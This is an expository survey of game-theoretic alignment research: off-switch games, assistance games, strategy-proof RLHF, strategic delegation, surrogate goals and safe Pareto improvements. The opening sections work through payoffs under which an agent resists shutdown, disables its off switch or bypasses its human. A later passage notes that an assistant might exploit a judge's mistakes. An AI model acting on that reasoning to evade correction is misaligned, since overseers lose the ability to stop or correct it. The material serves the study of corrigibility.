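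As an agent learns about θ, it grows more certain and has less reason to defer. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, because an agent that is right 99% of the time seldom needs correcting. Unjustified confidence is more dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in how programmers specify the possible rewards can remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and being stopped 0. A faulty prior makes the agent 99% sure that an action is good when the true probability is 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring. Carey would prefer a guarantee that relies on fewer assumptions, such as one that requires a single small, verified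 module to be correct instead of an entire prior.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve this problem by making it as uncertain as possible. An agent that is too uncertain can't tell which action to propose, and the resulting loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions available.

The argument also assumes that the agent can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. Suppose the agent in the example could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide. This would be worth 6, more than deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other sources of information the agent has and on how well its confidence matches the facts.

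*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to maximise the human's utility, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. If training has given an agent some other goal, the agent learns nothing about that goal from the human's wish to switch it off. The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate objectives, including one about whether the off switch still works, and proves that an agent with these objectives cooperates in a version of the off-switch game. Neither approach relies on the agent's uncertainty to make it defer.

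### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an agent has some code that is supposed to delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

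| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always defers, the human must decide without knowing the type of code. With version 1.0 she expects a payoff of −1 and blocks the code, and with version 2.0 she expects 2 and allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent does best by running old code without asking and deferring only when the code is new. Old code brings an average of 1. When the agent defers, the human can infer that the code is new, so she allows it only on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. The agent therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though it shares her aims exactly and she is perfectly rational.

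Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it defers for only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. If the agent can send messages telling the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. But when messages are limited, adding one possible message can change the agent from always deferring to almost never deferring.

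These changes never lower the payoff if both sides play optimally. But a principal may want the off switch mainly as protection against an agent whose objective is wrong, and this protection weakens when the agent uses its own judgement more often. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down whenever an attentive human would have asked it to, but only under strict conditions. For example, the agent must know what the human observes, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

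### Building agents that play assistance games

Deferring also takes up the human's time. In the worked example, the agent gains 4 by deferring to a faultless human, so it should act at once if an interruption costs her more than 4. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to language models that receive ambiguous requests:

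1. The model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better it could act after each answer.
3. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the cost to the user of reading and answering it.

The researchers tested the method on simulated household tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Llama-3.1-70B satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model that earlier researchers had trained specifically for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, models using the method asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while models using the other methods asked more. Reasoning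 models that relied on their own judgement tended to ask fewer questions when they were allowed to reason for longer.

The method gives an existing model a decision procedure without training it, so what the model has learned to pursue does not change. The method looks only one question ahead, and language models simulated all the users.

Training an agent to play an assistance game from the start is harder, because the agent must plan while it is still uncertain about the goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially, but researchers continued to work with small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps a human build a house in a version of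 the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a plan that only the human can see. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for good moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

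Training also requires a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and trained models to imitate them. Imitation alone built too slowly, while models that only maximised the score built too fast and acted unlike people. A combination of imitation and planning worked best. With this simulated human, the results on new houses were as follows:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
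|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other excess blocks. The theory predicts this kind of response, but players can easily undo a misplaced block, and the assistant had no off switch to disable.

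Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train language models in the same way, but have not tried it. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, but it could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the solver did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments without a critic.

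### Several people, one agent

When an agent assists one person, the two share a payoff, so she has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) defines a *multi-principal assistance game* as one in which an agent serves several people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. In such a game, each person may misstate her preferences so that the agent does more of what she wants. People may also do this with an agent that bargains or bids for one person alone.

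Language models already learn from many people at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when annotators disagree, this training not only estimates a reward but also combines their preferences, as an election does. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the usual method can amount to a *Borda count*, in which each annotator gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it.

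Suppose three annotators rank four answers from best to worst. The first two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators 1 and 2 together** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Annotator 3, honest** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| **Annotator 3, strategic** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

By ranking A last, the third annotator makes B win.

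A different voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, as *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) recounts. The theorem applies to voting rules that involve no chance, allow voters to have any preferences and let at least three outcomes win. Every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), an earlier paper with the same main title as Fickinger and colleagues', notes that the theorem also applies to assistance games with several principals.

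One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose three people want an assistant to have a caution level of 2, 3 and 7, and each prefers levels closer to her own. If the designer uses the average, honest reports give 4, but the third person can get exactly 7 by reporting 16. If the designer uses the median, the result is 3, and nobody can move it closer to her own preference by lying. Such a rule is *strategy-proof*, which means that honesty is a dominant strategy. But the median fits people's preferences less closely than the average of honest reports, with a sum of squared differences of 17 rather than 14. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) describes the same conflict between strategy-proofness and fit in statistical prediction, and notes that a rule that ignores every report is also strategy-proof.

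### The price of honest feedback

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) work out this loss for RLHF. They show that two methods designed for annotators who disagree are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single annotator can make the result almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

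They also prove that with *k* annotators, any strategy-proof method can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof treats RLHF as a voting problem and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result. For example, suppose a method always follows one of ten annotators, who values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other nine value Y at 1 and X at 0. The method picks X, which has an average value of 0.1, although Y's average is almost 1. More data can't help, because the method picks X even when everyone's preferences are fully known.

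Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit with an extra assumption, that developers can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much weight each annotator puts on each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

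With *d* features and *n* comparisons from each annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The loss in average value is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term arises because the median differs from the average, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second comes from estimation error and increases with more annotators. If all the omitted constants were 1, ten features and 1,000 annotators would make the first term 0.1, but each annotator would have to make a billion comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1 as well. The method may do much better than this upper limit.

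The assumption about features may often fail, since more thorough answers are usually longer. The median can also stay far from the average no matter how many annotators there are. For example, if 60% of people don't care about a feature and 40% care about it a great deal, the median weight is zero.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules for using reported preferences are strategy-proof. For a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when each person in effect gets her favourite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. A second-price auction works similarly, because a bidder's own bid doesn't affect the price at which she can win.

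One such rule holds a separate vote on each choice. Because each vote has only two options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't exclude this rule. It counts which response people prefer but not how strongly, because otherwise they would gain by exaggerating. Six people with a slight preference can therefore outvote four who would suffer serious harm. Another rule picks a person at random and follows her preferences throughout. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can get the same average results from a single model without picking anyone at random.

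Designers can also arrange for people to lose something by lying. Some researchers propose paying annotators for truthful feedback, although *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that workers may misreport to increase their pay as well as their influence. Fickinger and colleagues need no payments, because their agent learns from work that people do for their own benefit. A person who pretends to prefer paperclips has to make paperclips she doesn't want. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy, without a dictator and with more than two possible outcomes, provided that people produce a large enough share of the total value themselves. In the office example, the human makes 2 items and the agent makes 90 or 100, so she could give up a little in her own work and gain much more from the agent's.

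## Objectives for agents that act for people with different interests

If each person has her own agent, nobody has to compete for influence over a shared one. Giving an agent exactly its principal's objective, which seems the natural choice, may serve her worse than giving it a different one, because other players respond to how the agent behaves.

### Why an owner may not want a profit-maximising agent

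Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus their total output, and each owner lets an agent choose the firm's output. If each agent maximises its own firm's profit, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose the first owner tells its agent to maximise profit plus a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, and the rival knows this. The agent produces 6 units, and the rival's agent does best to cut its output to 3. The first firm earns 18 and the rival 9. Although the first agent no longer maximises profit alone, its firm earns more than before because the rival produces less.

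The rival owner can pay a bonus too. Its best reply to a bonus of 3 is 2.25, which raises its profit from 9 to 10.1 and cuts the first firm's to 11.8. Once both pay 2.4 per unit, neither owner can raise its profit by changing its bonus alone.

| Bonus per unit (firm 1, firm 2) | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| 2.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |

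Economists call this problem *strategic delegation*, and John Vickers analysed it in 1985. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, although their customers benefit from the lower price.

The best way to distort an agent's objective depends on the game. Suppose instead that the agents set prices, and each firm sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Profit-maximising agents charge 4, and each firm earns 32. An owner gains by making its agent less aggressive. If its agent charges 4.29, the rival's agent raises its price to 4.07, and the owner's firm earns 32.1 while the rival earns 33.2.

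Strategic delegation also works only if the rival knows about the distortion. In the output game, a rival unaware of the bonus of 3 would keep producing 4 units. The first agent would then produce 5.5, and its firm would earn only 13.75.

### Misreporting to one's own learning agent

Owners of learning agents don't need to announce anything, because the rival's agent adjusts to what it observes. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who use such agents, for example to bid for advertising space:

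1. Each user enters some private parameters into her agent, such as her production cost or the value of an advertisement. She can enter false ones.
2. The agents play the game many times. Each minimises its regret according to the parameters it received.
3. Each user gets the average payoff from this play, calculated with her true parameters.

When the users choose what to enter, they are playing a game with each other, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the *meta-game*. In this game a user enters one false number at the start, whereas a leader that manipulates a learner has to vary its play over time.

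One class of games they analyse is the output game with production costs. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost honestly to their agents, each earns 1/36. A firm that reports 3/8 instead earns 1/32 if the other is honest. In the meta-game's equilibrium, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. Apart from scale, this is the duopoly above, since understating the cost has the same effect as a bonus for each unit.

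Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in all such duopolies, total output in the meta-game's equilibrium is at least as high as under honesty. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both were honest. But a firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes gain by understating them so far that the rival's agent stops producing. Honesty is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway or both have zero costs. The zero-cost exception arises because users in this model cannot report a negative cost.

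Even a user with a dominant strategy can gain by lying to her agent. The following game resembles one of their examples, with user 1's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is user 1's dominant strategy. If both users report honestly, her agent learns to play Bottom, the other agent learns to play Left, and both users earn 2. If she instead tells her agent that Top and Left together are worth 5 to her rather than 1, the agents' play cycles. Over time, her agent plays Top half the time and the other plays Left a quarter of the time. Her true payoff averages 3, and the other user's rises to 2.5. If the other user also misreports, their payoffs can approach 3 and 4.

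Misreporting therefore helps both users in this game and usually hurts both in the duopoly. In games like matching pennies, one user wants the agents' choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A single user can gain by lying in these games, but in equilibrium both get the same payoffs as if they had been honest.

This matters for rules that designers made incentive compatible for people who act directly. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan show that when users bid through common kinds of regret-minimising agents, the second-price auction stops being incentive compatible and the first-price auction becomes so. The second-price auction fails partly because a losing agent earns nothing from any bid below the winning one, so it never learns to bid its full value. Suppose a slot is worth 50 to one user and 60 to her rival. If she bids directly against an honest rival, winning costs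 her 60. If she tells her agent that the slot is worth 100, the agent learns to win every time, and the rival's agent may keep bidding any amount up to 60. If those bids average 40, she gains 10 per round.

The theorems describe long-run averages in games where no-regret play can lead to only one result. A user must also know a good deal about the other users to choose a profitable lie. The theorems also apply to agents with no swap regret, so an algorithm that outsiders cannot manipulate doesn't necessarily give its own user a reason to tell it the truth.

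### Measuring alignment and cooperation separately

When one owner pays a bonus of 3 per unit, that owner gains, but the two firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) ask what the principals as a group need from their agents. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and an agent's payoffs may differ from its principal's.

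In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is each car's dominant strategy, so both take it and get 3. They would average 4 if they took different roads. Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that affect how well the principals do, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

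- Individual alignment (IA) measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, after correcting for differences in scale.
- Individual capability (IC) is how much of the available gain an agent secures, given what the others do. If the other car takes the beach road, the motorway is worth 6 and the beach road 0, so a car that averages 4.5 has a capability of 0.75.
- Collective alignment (CA) measures how close the agents' preferences are to the preferences of the group as a whole.
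- Collective capability (CC) measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best result for the group. If the cars average 3.5, it is 0.5.

Any of these can change while the other three stay the same, so a high score on one cannot stand in for a test of another. If the agents measure payoffs on the same scale as their principals, the average payoff that the principals lose compared with the best possible outcome is at most

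(4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)

The first term comes from misaligned agents. Here n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is how much is at stake for principal i, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the difference between preferences. The second term comes from the agents' mistakes. It is the difference between w₀, the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε, the worst average payoff they could get with mistakes of the size their capability allows. The third term comes from the agents' failure to coordinate, and w* is the best average payoff they could achieve. For capable cars that share their passengers' preferences, the first two terms are zero and the bound is (1 − CC) × (4 − 3).

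A separate bound covers collective alignment. Each car would do best with the motorway to itself, which is worth 6, but the best possible average is 4. The bound limits this gap according to how much the players' preferences conflict. Better coordination can't close the gap, which is part of the game itself.

Perfect alignment and capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. The principals' total payoff may still be lower than it could be. If two cars maximise their combined payoff, and one car's payoffs are on a scale ten times larger than the other's, they will nearly always favour that car's passenger. For any error rate above zero, however small, there is a game in which agents that play perfectly would all get their favourite outcome, but agents with that error rate could get almost the worst.

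Sourbut and colleagues checked the bounds on randomly generated games. In games with about ten outcomes, the principals' welfare rose with each measure when the others were held at 0.9, and alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The bounds became looser in larger games.

The measures would also be hard to use on deployed systems. An outsider can estimate alignment from a sample of outcomes and payoffs, but judging capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which their behaviour may never reveal. The results don't account for how principals respond to one another's choice of agents, so an individual principal could still be tempted to use a bonus.

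### Surrogate goals

An opponent that knows what an agent values can use that knowledge to threaten the agent. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, both sides lose.

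A *surrogate goal*, described by Tobias Baumann in 2017, is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal values. Bob might make his agent object to Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it objects to her spending $100 on advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Suppose that leaving the market costs Bob 60 and brings Alice 80, that the advertisements would cost Bob 150, and that his agent gives in to 70% of threats.

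| | Alice, either threat | Bob, advertising threat | Bob, burning threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (70%) | 80 | −60 | −60 |
| Agent refuses (30%) | −100 | −150 | 0 |
| Average | 26 | −87 | −42 |

Alice does just as well as before, so she has no reason to oppose the arrangement. Bob loses less because a failed threat no longer harms him. He doesn't have to work out whether Alice would carry out her threat, or what payment would be fair to make her go away.

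This works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often. If it reasoned that burnt money does Bob no harm and so refused that threat more often, Alice would go back to threatening to run advertisements. She must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, and burning the money must cost her no more than advertising.

If Bob's agent cares equally about both goals, Alice is indifferent between the threats and might still choose to threaten advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat. But if Alice never notices the surrogate goal, he will have changed how his agent responds to real threats, perhaps for the worse.

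Oesterheld and Riché's team tried to give language models this surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared three main methods. One was a prompt that explained the goal, and another was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. The third split the task into separate prompts:

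1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that the other side would otherwise have made.
3. In a new conversation with no mention of surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

If the first two steps succeed, the model cannot treat the threats differently, because it never sees the original threat when it decides. With both fine-tuning and the three-step method, the model responded much as it did to ordinary threats. The simple prompt did much worse.

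A surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making a threat. For example, Bob would not want his agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios of this kind, the three-step method changed the probability of the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

The experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of them gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones until the researchers changed the instructions. No opponent chose which threat to make, so the results show that a model can respond in the required way, but not that surrogate goals would deflect threats in practice.

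### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves no player worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a *safe Pareto improvement* as a change to a game that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. Either country can demand the desert or let the other have it, and sending an army is always better than not sending one. If both demand the desert and send armies, the resulting war lowers each country's utility by 3. The countries cannot predict whether their representatives will avoid war.

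They could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war:

| | Value to the representatives in both games | Value to the countries with armies | Value to the countries without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
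| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. Three of the four outcomes are worth as much to the countries as they were before, and the fourth is no longer a war.

The argument needs two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never use a strategy if another one is better no matter what the opponent does, and removing such strategies doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the strategies and the scales of the payoffs. Neither assumption requires predicting which equilibrium the representatives will reach.

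Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's. A country that sent its army against an unarmed neighbour would gain 5, and the neighbour would lose 5.

Sometimes one principal can make both principals better off by changing only its own agent's objective. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and must also agree on which of two projects to work on. The first robot has an incentive to steal from the resource, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's principal can commit it not to steal and adjust its payoffs so that it bargains over the projects just as before. The second robot then has no reason to keep guarding.

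Oesterheld and Conitzer assume throughout that the representatives have no conflicting interests of their own. A safe Pareto improvement can therefore reduce the harm from conflict between principals, but it does not stop an agent from ignoring the goal it was given. Deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Agreeing on an improvement

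A game may have many safe Pareto improvements, and the principals may prefer different ones. In the desert example, the countries could agree that if both representatives demand the desert, the first country gets it, for payoffs of 2 and 0. They could instead agree that the second country gets it. Either agreement is better than war for both countries, but each prefers the one that gives it the desert, so they could have the same dispute again over which agreement to adopt.

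A principal may also worry that less harmful conflict will encourage the other side to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that a principal should join only if the other side's demands would be the same whether or not it joined. This requires some way to check what the other side would have demanded otherwise.

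*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that can make such checks because they are programs that read one another's code. When their usual strategies would lead to conflict, the programs switch to a better outcome, provided both are willing. Under certain conditions, every player prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the desert example, each country would get at least 0 instead of −3. One condition is that players don't expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against them.

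Timing may matter too. Two AI systems could each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource before either learns what the other has done, and it would then be too late for a safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if principals adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Letting agents read one another's code doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that it can make both aggressive and cooperative commitments more credible.

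### Commitments that others can check

To trust a surrogate goal, an opponent has to know what the agent is actually trying to do, which may require looking inside the agent. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose breach would be visible afterwards. A court could enforce such promises, or a player could keep them to protect its reputation.

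Their main tool is a *token game*. Two countries dispute a seaway, and each can claim the unowned part by announcement or with its navy. They agree to write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices together. They then act as a fixed rule prescribes for that pair of choices:

| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
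| Only the first uses its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second uses its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both use their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries have no reason to choose differently, and no outcome is worse for either of them. The better payoffs come from joint plans that neither country would carry out alone. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the payoffs are 8 and −1. Choosing by a public lottery which country uses its navy, with odds of two to one, gives averages of 5 and 2. If both write "navy", they toss a coin between a shared announcement and a real clash, which averages −4. (The paper's table has −5.5 here, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

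The risk of a clash has to remain, because without it both countries would have more reason to write "navy". The payoffs are also averages, so a country can still lose in a particular case.

In a two-player game, token games of this kind cannot help if two outcomes with different payoffs are already efficient, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing. Each player's new payoff must be a straight-line function of the old one. The payoffs of efficient outcomes cannot change, so this function must keep two different payoffs the same, and the only straight line that does so keeps every payoff the same.

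Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises not to use certain actions. Deciding whether some set of these promises is a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, but a computer can find the answer quickly for token games with lotteries. If the players can credibly reveal how they would have played, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever some outcome they might have reached is inefficient.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments. In one version, two players face a game of chicken. If both dare, each loses 9. Every other outcome gives them 6 in total, split 5 and 1 or 3 and 3. The players choose their moves in a token game but always carry out an outcome worth 6 in total. If both chose "dare", they pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, as in the original game. They sell the right to this payment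 in advance and split the proceeds whatever happens. An outsider who thinks that each player dares one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for that right.

The sale must not affect how the two players play, so they make no other commitments before it and keep the price hidden until afterwards. The outsider takes an ordinary gamble and could lose if both dare less often than expected.

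In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, allowing payments between the players made improvements more common and larger. It also tended to make them harder to agree on, because the players had more ways to divide the gain.

### Objectives that opponents know

A designer has to work out which objectives keep their good properties when other players know them and adapt. Let u be what a principal wants and v the objective it gives its agent. The other players learn v, then choose strategies, or objectives for their agents, that serve their own interests. A property of the agent is robust if it holds under every such response. The property might be that the principal does at least as well by u as it would with some other objective, that the agent still accepts correction, or that nobody can gain by threatening the agent.

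Even the simplest choice, v = u, can do badly. In the duopoly, suppose the first owner fixes its agent's bonus and the rival owner then picks the best bonus for its own agent.

| Bonus for the first agent | First firm's profit if the rival's agent maximises profit | First firm's profit if the rival owner adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (v = u) | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 12 |

A bonus of 3 is best against a rival that doesn't adapt, and a bonus of 4 is best against one that does. Neither bonus works in every setting, because an owner whose agent sets prices would want to make it less aggressive instead.

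Safe Pareto improvements come closer to a robust objective, because no outcome gets worse for any principal. But they apply to a game that the principals understand in advance, and they preserve each side's existing bargaining strength, so an agent that would have given in to most threats still does.

Much less is known about whether an agent will keep deferring to a human when an opponent is present. In the off-switch game, an agent stops deferring to a human who makes the wrong choice too often. An opponent that could mislead the human often enough would therefore remove the agent's reason to defer, without changing the agent's objective.

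Working out what "every such response" covers also requires a theory of how the other players will behave. UK AISI lists as an open problem which kind of equilibrium to use for AI systems that can make credible commitments, because the standard ones may rule out behaviour that such systems could sustain. It also asks how much agents should be able to see of one another to encourage cooperation or discourage collusion. A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the opponent knows about it, so keeping objectives secret would not settle the matter.
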